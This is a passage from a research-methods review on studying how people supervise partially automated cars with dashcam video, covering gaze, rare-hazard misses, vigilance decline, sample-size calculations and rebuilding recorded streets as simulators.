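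In another Delft study, *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision* (de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues, 2023), 1,378 people online each rated 100 of 210 images from 0 to 10. The images were stills from real footage of German roads. When the team split the raters into two halves, the images' average ratings correlated at 0.98, so a different crowd would have put the images in nearly the same order.

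Individuals' ratings were far less consistent, correlating with the crowd's at only 0.41 on average. A researcher can therefore rely on a crowd's ratings when choosing clips, but shouldn't treat one viewer's unusual ratings as a sign of inattention.

The average rating depends mostly on what is in the picture. De Winter and colleagues predicted it fairly well (a correlation of 0.75) from the number of people that software detected, the apparent size of other road users, and the speed of the car. In *Prediction of effort and eye movement measures from driving scene components* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter), 15 people imagined receiving control of a car in 60 real three-second dashcam clips. Their ratings of the effort involved also varied with features of the scene, such as the curve of the road.

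Images recorded at higher speeds got lower risk ratings, probably in part because people drive faster on roads that look safe. Viewers also couldn't see how fast the car was moving. The image rated riskiest shows an oncoming car close ahead, but the recording car was almost stationary at the time, which would have been obvious in a video.

### Gaze depends on the instructions

In *What Attracts the Driver's Eye?*, Eisma, Eijssen and de Winter (2022) show why the share of time that someone looks at the road can be a misleading measure of attention. Twenty students supervised a supposedly self-driving car in three two-minute motorway videos from a truck-driving game, while a laboratory eye tracker recorded their gaze. In one condition they only monitored the car. In another they also pressed a key whenever its speed crossed 100 km/h, and in a third they held down an arrow key while another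 vehicle was alongside.

| Task | Windscreen | Left mirror | Right mirror | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 65–68% | 10–17% | 5–8% | 13–15% |
| Also watching the speed | 43–50% | 8–12% | 3–5% | 37–43% |
| Also watching for vehicles alongside | 62–72% | 13–21% | 5–8% | 7–12% |

The ranges cover the three videos. Students whom the researchers had asked to watch the speed spent about 40% of the time looking at the dashboard. A camera that measured only whether their eyes were on the road would have marked them as distracted.

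Where students looked also depended on what was happening on the road. More of them looked at the left mirror as an overtaking vehicle came closer, and they tended to check the speedometer when the road was empty. Gaze could therefore be scored by event, for example by whether a viewer checked the mirror while a car was overtaking. This needs a laboratory eye tracker, because webcam errors of several centimetres would be too large to tell whether a viewer looked at an area as small as a mirror.

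The size of these effects may not carry over to real supervision. Each student saw every video six times and could have learned when the overtaking would happen. In half the trials, a red outline directed the student's gaze to the mirrors, dashboard or windscreen. The analysis excluded these trials, but the habit of looking where the outline had appeared may have persisted in the others. The screen covered only about 30 degrees of the student's field of view and showed no rear-view mirror.

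Even perfect gaze data would not fully measure attention, because people sometimes look at an object without registering it. Some drivers have crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

### Questions after a frozen scene

Researchers can stop the video and ask viewers what they took in. The best-known version of this method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which a simulation freezes without warning and the participant answers questions about where things were and how fast they were moving.

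*Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) combined such a test with eye tracking and a choice of action. Participants watched 28 animated clips of 1 to 20 seconds, showing a three-lane motorway from a car in the middle lane at 100 km/h. In 16 of the clips, the car ahead braked to a standstill, and cars in the neighbouring lanes sometimes blocked the way round it. The analysis covered 32 participants and excluded eight others, some of whom had misunderstood the task, for example by confusing "take over" with "overtake".

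After each clip, participants had five seconds to choose between swerving left, swerving right, braking and doing nothing. They then rated the danger, rebuilt the scene by placing cars on a plan of the road, and rated how hard the rebuilding was.

Participants were better at noticing hazards than at choosing the right response. In the 498 hazard trials they answered, they chose some kind of takeover in 480 (96%), but the right one in only 388 (78%). A browser study that let participants respond only by pressing the space bar would have recorded the 96% but missed the errors in which takeover they chose.

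The rebuilt scenes predicted these decisions poorly. People who placed the right number of cars were no better at choosing what to do (correlation 0.01), although those who misjudged the cars' speeds chose worse (−0.43). When the left lane was blocked and participants correctly swerved right, they still left the blocking car out of the rebuilt scene 31% of the time. They may have seen the car and forgotten it, been unable to place it on an overhead plan after watching from the driver's seat, or swerved right by luck. Critics of SAGAT have long argued that it tests memory rather than awareness, and these results lend that criticism some support.

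A hazard made little difference to how accurately people rebuilt the scene, except in one-second clips. In those, participants placed the other cars less accurately when there was a hazard, and 10% were looking at the rear-view mirror by the end, compared with 48% when there was no hazard. Pupils also widened towards the end of the hazard clips, which is consistent with stress, but pupil size also responds to the brightness of the picture.

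In a second part, participants could stop the clip with the space bar as soon as they had decided how to take over. They rated the danger of most hazard clips at 50 to 60% of the scale, down from 70 to 80%, probably because they often stopped the clip before the car ahead got close. Danger ratings therefore can't be compared between studies that let people stop the video and studies that don't.

In a browser study, it makes sense to ask about what the supervisor would have needed to know, such as which lane was free, rather than how many cars were in view. The clips should also be long enough for viewers to take in the scene. In earlier work that Lu and colleagues describe, people needed about 7 seconds to learn the number and positions of the cars, and up to 20 seconds to learn their relative speeds as well. Questions during a long drive interrupt the watching and may make the viewer more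 alert, so most of them should come at the end or after the event being studied.

### Reports of mind wandering

Researchers can pause the video at unpredictable times and ask, "Just now, were you thinking about the drive or about something else?" Of the measures here, only this one can detect when a viewer is looking at the road but thinking about something else. It depends on people noticing where their thoughts were and admitting it, which is harder when the instructions have just made them responsible for the car.

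Each question also reminds people to concentrate. Four or five questions in a 20-minute drive would give a rough average for a group, but not a reliable score for one person. A question just before the failure would spoil the test, so it is safer to ask just after it and compare the answers of those who pressed and those who didn't. People who have just realized that they missed something may blame their mistake on mind-wandering, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

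### A model for viewers and clips

Calculating sensitivity separately for each person works badly with few trials, and it ignores differences between clips. Both Samara and Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend a mixed model of every single response instead. For viewer *i* and clip *j*, the probability of a press is

P(press) = Φ(*α* + *βh*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ*h*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ)

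where *h* is 1 for a clip with a hazard and 0 for a clip without, and Φ is the reverse of z, turning a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The other terms are:

- *α*, the tendency of a typical viewer to press at a typical safe clip;
- *β*, the typical viewer's sensitivity;
- *u*, how much more or less readily this viewer presses than others at safe clips;
- *w*, how much better or worse this viewer is at telling hazards from safe scenes;
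- *s*, how many presses this clip attracts from everyone.

The criterion is −(*α* + *β*/2). With Ben's figures, *α* is −2.05 and *β* is 2.58, which gives 0.76 as before. The terms *u*, *w* and *s* are random effects, meaning the model treats viewers and clips as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. In the statistics program R, the formula is `press ~ hazard + (hazard | viewer) + (1 | clip)`, with a probit link.

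The model uses data from all viewers to help estimate results for those with few trials, so it doesn't need the correction described above to handle someone who caught every hazard. To test whether people get worse during a session, the researcher adds time and its interaction with *h*. If *h* is coded as −½ and +½, the interaction coefficient is the change in sensitivity, and the time coefficient is the change in criterion with its sign reversed.

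### Why more viewers cannot replace more clips

Leaving out the clip term means assuming that the chosen clips are the only ones of interest, which Zloteanu and Vuorre call the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In their field, people watch videos and judge who is lying, and a few obviously bad liars may account for most of the correct judgments. In a supervision study, one obvious red light could likewise account for most of the correct responses.

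Suppose viewers miss 30% of failures on average. The miss rate varies between clips with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and between viewers with one of 15. If all *V* viewers see all *C* clips, the standard error of the average, which is roughly how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, is

√(15²/*V* + 20²/*C* + *r*/*VC*)

where *r* is the leftover variation in single responses, here about 1,475.

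| Viewers | Clips | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 40 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3.2 |

Recruiting ten times as many viewers barely helps when they all watch the same five clips, because any peculiarity of those clips remains in the result. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that when every participant sees the same stimuli, the chance of detecting a real effect typically levels off below 100%, no matter how many take part. Repeating a study with the same clips has the same weakness, and *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using a new and often larger set of stimuli.

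The example 40-minute session has this problem, since all 200 participants see the same failure at the same red light. The margin of error of 6 points applies only to that clip. As an estimate for failures in general, the result has a standard error of about 20 points. If the researcher prepared 20 different failures and showed each to 10 participants, the standard error would fall to about 5 points with the same number of people. Finding 20 usable failures takes much more work than recruiting more viewers, which is presumably why so many studies add viewers instead.

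Comparing conditions takes fewer clips than estimating a miss rate. If the same failures appear early for half the participants and late for the others, each clip's difficulty largely cancels out, though the effect of time may still differ from clip to clip. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that researchers who want to know why an effect occurs should worry less about having dozens of stimuli and more about how they choose them. Two clips that differ only in whether the brake lights of the car ahead are visible could reveal more about the effect of brake lights than 40 assorted near-misses.

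## Rare failures and long periods of watching

A supervisor's hardest task is to notice a failure after the car has driven well for hours. According to Corcoran and colleagues' figures, a partially automated car needed its driver to take over once every two and a half to four hours. If that driving were split into ten-second clips, only one clip in about 900 to 1,500 would require a takeover.

Video tests show hazards far more often than that. In *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, all 26 clips contained a developing hazard. Song and Wolfe put one in every clip of their first warning experiment and in half the clips of their second. Researchers do this mostly for practical reasons. If only one clip in 1,000 contained a hazard, showing one person 20 hazards would take 20,000 clips, or about 56 hours of ten-second clips.

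Many papers also do not report how rare the events were. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) reviewed 69 vigilance tasks from 39 publications on driving. Researchers reported the rate of target events for only 21% of the tasks that consisted of normal driving activity.

### What people miss when hazards are rare

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, ran five online experiments with dashcam clips lasting 333 milliseconds. The clips with a hazard ended just before the filmed driver visibly reacted, and the others came from stretches of footage without a hazard. Participants pressed one arrow key for a hazard and another for no hazard. In earlier work, people needed only 228 milliseconds on average to judge such clips with 80% accuracy.

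Sixteen drivers aged 20 to 35 took part in each experiment, except the fifth, which had 32. Each driver did two sessions of about half an hour on different days. In the first four experiments, 220 of the 440 clips in one session contained a hazard, compared with 20 of the 500 in the other. In the fifth, the numbers were 40 of 400 and 5 of 500.

| Experiment | Prevalence | Hazards missed | Sensitivity | Criterion |
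|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feedback after every clip | 50% → 4% | 18.2% → 39.7% | 2.31 → 2.53 | 0.24 → 0.99 |
| 2. No feedback after clips | 50% → 4% | 23.6% → 26.6% | 2.20 → 2.21 | 0.33 → 0.46 |
| 3. Feedback only after a miss | 50% → 4% | 16.1% → 25.6% | 2.22 → 2.49 | 0.12 → 0.52 |
| 4. Chance to correct each answer | 50% → 4% | 18.0% → 34.1% | 2.35 → 2.62 | 0.24 → 0.90 |
| 5. Rarer hazards | 10% → 1% | 36.6% → 56.9% | No reliable change | Rose |

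In the first experiment, the miss rate more than doubled when hazards became rare, while false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Sensitivity, the ability to tell a hazard from a safe scene, did not reliably change, but the drivers required more evidence before they reported a hazard. In the fourth experiment, misses still nearly doubled when people could change their answers, which rules out the simplest explanation, that they were pressing "no hazard" out of habit and regretting it.

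The figure for 1% prevalence is rough. Each person saw only five hazards in that session, so one miss changed their score by 20 percentage points.

### Why the caution pays in a test

The drivers had good reason to become more cautious about reporting hazards, because it improved their scores. If they had kept the miss and false-alarm rates of the 50% session, they would have answered about 91% of the clips correctly at 4% prevalence, but they got about 97%. Someone who never reported a hazard would have got 96%.

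Decision theory gives the best criterion for a viewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low. With prevalence *p*, a cost *F* for each false alarm and a cost *M* for each miss, it is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p* × *F*/*M*] / *d′*.

At 4% prevalence, with equal penalties for misses and needless presses and a sensitivity of 2.53, the best criterion is 1.26. The drivers' criterion was 0.99, so they pressed slightly more readily than the scoring rewarded. If the penalty for missing a hazard is 24 times the penalty for a needless press, the best criterion falls to zero.

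On the road, a miss can kill someone and a needless tap on the brake usually does very little harm, so a sensible supervisor should be much more willing to act than these viewers were. It is less certain that high stakes make people more willing to act. Kosovicheva and colleagues point out that experts miss rare abnormalities in medical images, where the stakes are also high.

When people weren't told whether they were right, the rise in misses was only three percentage points and could have been chance. A browser study without this feedback may therefore make rare hazards look easier to catch than they are on the road, where drivers judge for themselves whether they needed to brake. People supervising an automated car probably get similar feedback, since someone who waits to intervene at a red light and sees the car stop learns that waiting was fine. Fixed footage of a car that drives well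 would give viewers some of this feedback even if the researcher gives none.

Warning people about the effect did not measurably help. In the fifth experiment, half the drivers read "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it" before they began. However, 16 people per group may have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

Adding other hazards to keep viewers busy may not help either. In *Safety in numbers* (Beanland, Lenné and Underwood, 2014), 40 adults looked out for motorcycles and buses in a driving simulator. Half encountered many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half encountered the reverse, according to the Association for Psychological Science. People were slower to detect whichever vehicle was rare. Similarly, a supervisor who has just dealt with a dozen careless pedestrians could still be slow to notice that the car is running a red light.

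According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one team tried seven ways to keep people from missing rare targets in ordinary visual search, where people look for objects in still pictures. These included having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Practice clips before a supervised drive are a burst of this kind, so people may be most alert in the first few minutes of the drive.

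### Very dangerous hazards

Song and Wolfe examined whether people overlook rare hazards even when they are as obvious as a moose in the road. They combined the results of these five experiments with the danger ratings that 48 other drivers had given the same clips, and divided the hazards into four equal groups by rating.

In the experiment with full feedback, lowering hazard prevalence from 50% to 4% raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter. Drivers missed far fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but their miss rate for these still at least doubled when hazards were rare.

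The other experiments are less clear. When drivers could correct their answers, the increase for the most dangerous quarter of hazards was only 6 points, and Song and Wolfe could not reliably distinguish it from zero. Some of the worst misses in the first experiment may therefore have been accidental wrong answers. At 1% prevalence, each driver saw only about one hazard from each quarter, which is too few for a firm conclusion. The effect is most likely weaker for very dangerous hazards, but still present.

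Song and Wolfe also calculated how dangerous a clip had to be before drivers were as likely to report a hazard as not. On a scale from 0 to 1, this threshold rose when hazards were rare, by 0.30 with full feedback and by 0.13 with none. So rarity probably makes people somewhat less willing to report a hazard even without feedback, although the simpler analysis of the same data did not show this effect.

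### Forty minutes in a simulator

The effect of prevalence is separate from the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long someone has been watching. Kosovicheva and colleagues' two sessions were about equally long, so time spent watching can't explain the difference between them. In a long drive, however, the two effects are easy to confuse, because a viewer who gradually learns that hazards are rare will report fewer of them as the session goes on, even if they stay attentive.

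Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether people supervising a self-driving car get worse at spotting hazards over a 40-minute drive in a rendered simulator. Participants watched for vehicles stopped dangerously at intersections, which the automation supposedly could not detect, and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. The 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to the press release *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly and described the work as difficult and stressful.

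In a follow-up with 60 drivers, the same researchers varied how demanding the watching was. A stopped car appeared out of the fog every two or four seconds and vanished after a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out 38 cm into the lane. Drivers detected fewer of these when cars appeared more often and when they could not predict which side the next one would be on. New Atlas reported that accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over the 40 minutes, with most of the decline after the first ten minutes.

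The explanation is disputed. DeLucia suggested that people become complacent as they get used to the car driving itself. But the poorer results under heavier demands point towards overload, where watching uses up attention faster than people can restore it. Rice University (2019) quoted Greenlee as saying that drivers must stay alert and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening".

The experiment gives strong evidence that people get worse over time at a demanding monitoring task, but little evidence of how many failures the owner of a real car would miss. Judging 15 to 30 stopped cars a minute in fog is very different from watching over an uneventful motorway trip, and may tire people in a different way.

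Comparing supervisors with drivers is more informative because both groups can do the same detection task. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, found that performance held steady when people drove the simulated car themselves. When the car drove, false alarms increased over time and people became worse at telling hazards from safe scenes. Taking away the steering and braking therefore seems to contribute to the decline, which the task alone can't explain.

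### Long watches of recorded video

The closest thing to a long browser study is Mishler and Chen's *Boring but Demanding*. They showed 117 people a 45-minute recording of a drive and asked them to press the space bar whenever an oncoming car crossed the centre line, which 68 of the 1,350 oncoming cars did. As with dashcam footage, the participants could not influence the drive, but the road was computer-generated and they watched it in a laboratory.

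| Quarter of the hazards | Hazards detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 98.7% | 1.03 s |
| Second | 96.6% | 1.05 s |
| Third | 93.4% | 1.12 s |
| Fourth | 93.8% | 1.11 s |

The share of hazards that people missed rose from 1.3% to 6.2%. Sensitivity fell, and the criterion became more cautious, meaning that people were less willing to report a hazard. Part of the change in criterion may reflect what people had learned about how often hazards occur, since they came at about three a minute in the practice session and 1.7 a minute during most of the drive. Mishler and Chen doubt that this explains all of it, because the shift was smaller in one of their three groups even though all three had the same practice.

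That group had to answer eight simple general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. They detected 98.0% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% for people who were asked no questions. Another group answered questions about the road, such as the current speed limit, and did no better than those without questions. Mishler and Chen suggest that any question makes people more alert, but that looking for a speed-limit sign also takes their eyes off the oncoming cars.

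The result supports the earlier advice to interrupt a long drive as little as possible. If eight yes-or-no questions in 45 minutes can reduce the decline, a few pop-up attention checks might too.

The decline was much smaller than in Greenlee and colleagues' first experiment, probably because the hazards were easier to see and participants had five seconds to respond. Researchers can't assume that a figure from either experiment will hold for dashcam footage.

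No published study appears to have asked people to supervise real recorded driving for an hour with a single failure. Only 3% of the driving tasks that Cabrall and colleagues reviewed used video, and Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest testing longer, continuous video in future work. The simulator results make a decline likely with real footage too, but real streets are more varied than a straight computer-generated road, which may keep people interested for longer.

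### Rare clips and a single failure

Watching a hundred clips with one hazard among them differs from supervising an hour of driving with one failure. The viewer has to answer a question after each clip, but nobody questions a supervisor during a drive, so one whose mind has wandered can let the critical moment pass without ever deciding that it was safe. Each new clip also prompts the viewer to pay attention again, while an hour of steady driving offers few such prompts.

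Continuous driving has some advantages for a supervisor, who can see the junction coming, notice that the light is red and begin to wonder why the car isn't slowing. A clip lasting a third of a second removes most of that warning. Miss rates from brief clips could therefore be higher or lower than those in a real drive, and nobody has done the experiment needed to find out which.

Even the prevalence of a single failure depends on how the researcher counts. One failure in an hour is one in 1,200 three-second windows or one in 360 ten-second windows. But a viewer may treat each red light as a separate test. In the specimen session described earlier, the car stops at three or more red lights and fails to slow for one, a failure rate of up to 25%. If it stopped properly at 19 red lights instead of three, the rate would be 5%. Papers should report both the failures per hour and the number of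 similar situations that the car handled correctly.

### How many people one failure takes

If each participant meets one failure, the number of participants determines how precisely the study can estimate the miss rate. For *n* people and a miss rate *m*, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*).

Suppose 300 people each watch for 40 minutes and 20% of them miss the failure. The study uses 200 hours of watching to collect 300 useful responses, and the margin of error on the miss rate is about 4.5 percentage points.

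| Participants | Hours of watching | Margin at a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 14 points |
| 100 | 67 | 8 points |
| 300 | 200 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 667 | 2.5 points |

With 30 people, a 20% miss rate means that six missed the failure. A method better suited to small samples gives a range of about 10% to 37% for the true rate, which would be too wide to be of much use to a carmaker. These margins also apply only to the failure that people were shown. Estimating the miss rate for failures in general requires testing many different failures, as the previous section showed.

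Paying online participants for 200 hours would be affordable. Kosovicheva and colleagues paid £4.50 for a half-hour session, not counting a bonus for finishing both sessions. At that rate, 200 hours would cost £1,800 plus the recruitment platform's fees. Collecting the same 300 responses in a laboratory with one simulator would take five 40-hour weeks, even with no time between participants.

Simulator studies have usually been smaller. *Underload on the Road* lists nine experiments that each had 23 to 184 participants and a single critical event per drive. At a 20% miss rate, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points with 23 people and about 6 with 184, if all participants faced the same conditions. Such samples may be adequate for studying reaction times, since each driver who reacts supplies a measurement in seconds, but they give imprecise estimates of how many people fail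 to react at all.

Measuring a vigilance decrement takes even more people, because the failure must come early for half of them and late for the other half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%, a study needs about 290 people in each group, or 387 hours of viewing in total if each person watches for 40 minutes. For a rise from 20% to 25%, it needs nearly 1,100 people in each group.

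Ending the drive soon after the failure saves a lot of this time. If the early group finishes after 10 minutes, detecting the larger effect takes about 240 hours instead of 387. The researcher should still advertise the same maximum length and pay to everyone, or the short session will attract different people.

Dropouts can bias the comparison. People who get bored and close the page after 20 minutes never reach a failure at minute 35, so the late group keeps the more patient viewers and the decline looks smaller than it was. The paper should report how many people in each group left before the failure. It can also compare the late group with only the early participants who would have stayed that long, but the early group then has to keep watching after its failure, so its sessions are no longer shorter.

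### The second failure

Showing ten failures to each of 30 participants produces 300 responses, but responses from the same person tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.2, the 300 responses provide about as much information as 107 responses from different people. Showing each person several failures can be worthwhile for questions about visibility or reaction time.

Showing each participant ten failures doesn't work for measuring how often people miss a failure they aren't expecting. Before the first failure, participants know only from the researcher that the car can fail. Afterwards, they have seen it happen and will probably watch the next red light much more closely. The other nine responses measure how well people supervise a car they already distrust.

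A day's break between sessions may not erase the effect of what drivers saw in the first one. In Kosovicheva and colleagues' fifth experiment, drivers who did the 10% session first changed their criterion, or how readily they reported hazards, by 0.63 between sessions, compared with 0.26 for those who did the 1% session first. The researchers had not planned this comparison and found no reliable order effect in the first four experiments, so the evidence is modest. Still, five of the nine single-event experiments in the Tufts review tested the same people in every condition, and anyone who drove more than once could have met a second event on a later drive.

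Some participants will miss the first failure and remain unsuspecting. Testing them with a second failure still gives a biased result, because people who missed the first are probably less attentive on average than the full sample. Participants who caught the first failure will be on guard for the second, so combining the two groups produces a miss rate that describes neither.

To check that the error is visible in the footage, the researcher can follow the main failure with a comparable clip, this time warning participants that the car is about to make a mistake. Half the participants should see clip A as the surprise and clip B with the warning, and the other half the reverse. If 30% miss the error in a clip without a warning but only 3% miss it with one, the error was visible and most of those who missed it could have caught it. If 25% still miss it after a warning, the picture is probably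 too small or the error too subtle, and the researcher should replace the clip before attributing misses to inattention.

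## What is lost when the supervisor cannot steer or brake

Fixed footage can show that a participant noticed a problem and decided to act, but it cannot show whether the action would have worked. For example, suppose three people are each supervising a car that approaches a stationary van at 50 km/h on a dry road. Each starts braking 16.1 m from the van. The first brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 4 m short. The second brakes at 5 m/s² and hits the van at about 20 km/h. The third starts at 3 m/s², sees half a second later that this isn't enough, brakes fully and hits the van at walking pace. In a browser study, all three could have pressed the space bar at the same moment and got the same score.

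### What a viewer goes without

The third driver corrected a first response that was too weak. Drivers also correct responses that are too strong, easing off the brake when they realize the car was already slowing down. Viewers of fixed footage cannot tell whether they responded too strongly or too weakly.

Viewers also feel no motion. When a car brakes comfortably at 3 m/s², the driver easily feels a forward pull of about 30% of their body weight. After half a second, the car is only 38 cm behind where it would have been at a steady speed, which is hard to see in a video. A viewer may therefore press the key as the car approaches a red light, when a supervisor in the car would already have felt it slowing. This would make false alarms more common in the browser than on the road.

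A supervisor with their hands on the wheel can often feel it turn before the car visibly changes direction, but one who only presses a space bar gets no such warning. Feeling the wheel turn may be one reason why drivers in the motorcycle experiment by George and colleagues reacted sooner when they shared the steering with the automation.

Mirrors matter most once the supervisor has decided to act, because swerving is safe only if the next lane is free. A forward-facing dashcam records nothing behind the car, so a study using its footage cannot test whether people would swerve into an overtaking lorry.

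Finally, a viewer's mistakes have no consequences, since nobody gets hurt if they miss a hazard and no passenger complains if they brake for nothing. *A First Step toward the Understanding of Implicit Learning of Hazard Anticipation*, a paper on training with a moped simulator, cites earlier work in which brief changes in how well the skin conducts electricity indicated that people were more emotionally engaged when riding than when passively viewing the same scenes. The lack of consequences could make viewers less attentive, but it could also make them more willing to press, so the overall effect on miss rates is hard to predict.

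### Driving, supervising and watching

Defenders of fixed footage can reply that a Level 2 supervisor doesn't affect the car either until they touch the controls, so up to that point a recording can show exactly what a live scene would have shown. Fixed footage would then measure the supervisor's first response properly and lose only what comes after it.

People may look at the same footage differently when they know they can't act on it. Mackenzie and Harris, in *Eye movements and hazard perception in active and passive driving*, compared a simulated drive with a similar task on video. When driving, people scanned the road less, looked closer to the front of the car, and responded to hazards later than when they only watched. So a video test probably overstates how well ordinary drivers spot hazards. Supervisors might do as well as the viewers, since they don't steer either, but the experiment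 did not include supervisors.

Three other experiments kept the view more nearly the same while changing who was in control. All three used computer-generated scenes.

Mars and Navarro (2012), in *Where We Look When We Drive*, recorded the gaze of 17 people in a simulator without a moving cabin. Each person steered for four laps of a 3.4 km winding road and, for another four, rested their hands on a wheel that a motor turned. Half the laps included an obstacle that participants had to steer around, so they had to be ready to take over. Mars and Navarro balanced the order of the two conditions across participants, so practice or tiredness is unlikely to explain the results.

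In bends, drivers tend to look near the tangent point, where the inside edge of the road seems to reverse direction. Mars and Navarro found that participants spent 72.2% of the time looking at the area around this point when they were steering and 67.5% when they weren't. The difference appeared in six of the seven bends analysed. When participants weren't steering, they looked more often towards the exit of the bend.

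The view differed slightly between the two conditions. On average, participants drove 40 cm to the inside of the lane's centre, while the automation stayed within 24 cm of it. Participants also seem to have controlled the speed throughout, which makes the automated condition closer to Level 1 than Level 2.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, matched the view exactly. Twelve people went round an oval track at a constant 29 km/h. In some trials they steered, and in others the simulator replayed one of their own earlier trials or played a recording that was the same for everyone. Participants kept their hands on the wheel, which turned by itself during the automated trials, and had to take over when they heard a beep. None realized that some of the automated trials replayed their own steering.

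| Who or what was steering | How far ahead people looked, on average |
|---|---|
| The participant | 2.00 s |
| Replay of the participant's own steering | 2.17 s |
| Standard recording | 2.22 s |

At that speed, the largest of these differences is less than 2 m of road. In all three conditions, people's eyes fixed on a point on the road, followed it as it came closer, then jumped to a point further on. The standard recording is the most like a dashcam clip because somebody else's steering produced it, and people watched it almost as they watched their own.

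There was little else to watch, though. The scene consisted of white lines on a grassy plane, and the bends were always the same. Mole and colleagues cite an earlier study with unfamiliar bends in which automation raised the share of gaze on distant points in corners from 4.5% to 32.3%, a much bigger effect than in their own. They do not expect their result to carry over directly to real roads, where a supervisor may be looking at a shop window or a phone.

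Li, Kambara and Koike (2025), in *Neural signatures of engagement in driving*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 11 people playing a racing game. They first drove four to seven laps of the Monza circuit, which took 15 to 20 minutes. After a break of 5 to 10 minutes, they put their hands on their knees and watched a replay of their own drive. Li and colleagues asked them to monitor the replay as if they were overseeing an automated car.

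Theta activity, a slow brain rhythm that tends to increase with mental control, was stronger over the front of the brain when people were driving than when they were watching. This difference remained significant after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but many of the others were exploratory or were no longer significant after correction. Software trained on data from the other participants could tell whether a new person was driving or watching 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

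Everyone drove first and watched the replay second, so the order could explain some of the difference. Participants were probably more tired during the replay, and they already knew how the drive would end. Comparing bends with straights within each session is more convincing. Theta activity increased in bends when people were driving but not when they were watching. Bends and straights alternated throughout, so fatigue can't easily explain this, although knowing what was coming might. Li and colleagues acknowledge that watching a replay does not fully reproduce the demands of supervising at Level 2 or 3.

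These results support only part of the defenders' reply. In the 2012 and 2021 experiments, the participants who weren't steering were supervisors of a kind, since they held a wheel and expected to need it, and their gaze was much like a driver's. Li and colleagues compared drivers with viewers who had no controls, and found a difference in brain activity. None of the experiments compared supervisors with viewers, the comparison that matters for a browser study. They measured gaze or brain activity, and did not report how often people missed the automation's mistakes.

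A simulator study could test whether being able to brake affects how often supervisors miss a failure. Two groups would watch the same automated drive with the same silent failure, one with a working brake and the other knowing that the pedal only records their response. The scene would be identical for both until someone pressed the pedal, so a difference in miss rates would show the effect of being able to act. If the miss rates were equal, researchers could put more trust in first responses to fixed footage. Testing half of each group in a moving cabin would also show how much motion affects miss rates.

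### Rebuilding a recorded street

Researchers may eventually be able to give participants working controls while still showing them real streets. Software can turn a recording into a three-dimensional scene and then draw the view from wherever the participant's car goes. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) built much of what this requires, using ordinary dashcam videos of American roadworks. Their aim was to train and test driving software, but a supervision study would need the same steps.

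1. **Find the camera's position in each frame.** Software matches details such as the corners of windows from one frame to the next. It relies on parallax, the way nearby objects shift against distant ones as the camera moves. A car driving straight ahead produces little parallax, and a single camera can't distinguish a small object nearby from a large one far away. Ghosh and colleagues solved both problems by adding Google Street View images of the same streets, which come with known locations.

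2. **Estimate the distance to everything in the picture.** Each pixel then becomes a point in space, **x** = *d* K⁻¹**u**, where **u** is the pixel's position in the image, *d* is its depth and K describes the camera's lens and sensor.

3. **Separate the moving objects.** Software detects cars, people and traffic cones, follows them from frame to frame and places each one in the three-dimensional scene.

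4. **Make the scene drawable.** The usual technique is Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of soft-edged coloured blobs. The software adjusts their position, shape, colour and transparency until the view from each recorded position matches the original frame.

5. **Connect the controls.** Many times a second, a program works out where the participant's steering and braking have taken the car and draws the scene from there.

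6. **Decide how other road users behave.** They can repeat their recorded movements or follow rules for reacting to the participant. If they only repeat them, a pedestrian who waited for the filmed car to pass will keep waiting even after the participant has stopped to let them cross.

Ghosh and colleagues did not complete the fifth step for a human driver. Driving software can control a car in their simulator, but it receives a map and a list of objects instead of camera images. They leave camera images to future work.

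With a rebuilt scene, the researcher would no longer need to cut near-miss clips before the filmed driver reacts. The simulator could ignore that driver's braking and keep the car moving towards the hazard at a steady speed. If the participant braked, they could see the car slow down.

Braking should be much easier to simulate than steering. A participant who brakes stays on the path the dashcam followed and reaches each point later, so the software already has pictures of the buildings and road from nearly the right position. Moving objects are harder, because the participant may see them from a distance or angle the dashcam never recorded. If the participant stops at a junction that the filmed car drove through, the simulator also has to generate the traffic that crossed after that car left.

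### How accurate the rebuilt scenes are

Dash2Sim rebuilt 4,244 of 4,375 videos, or 97%. They come from 17 cities and add up to about 35 hours of driving, mostly in daylight and good weather. The collection includes roadworks but no crashes, since none of the drivers had an incident.

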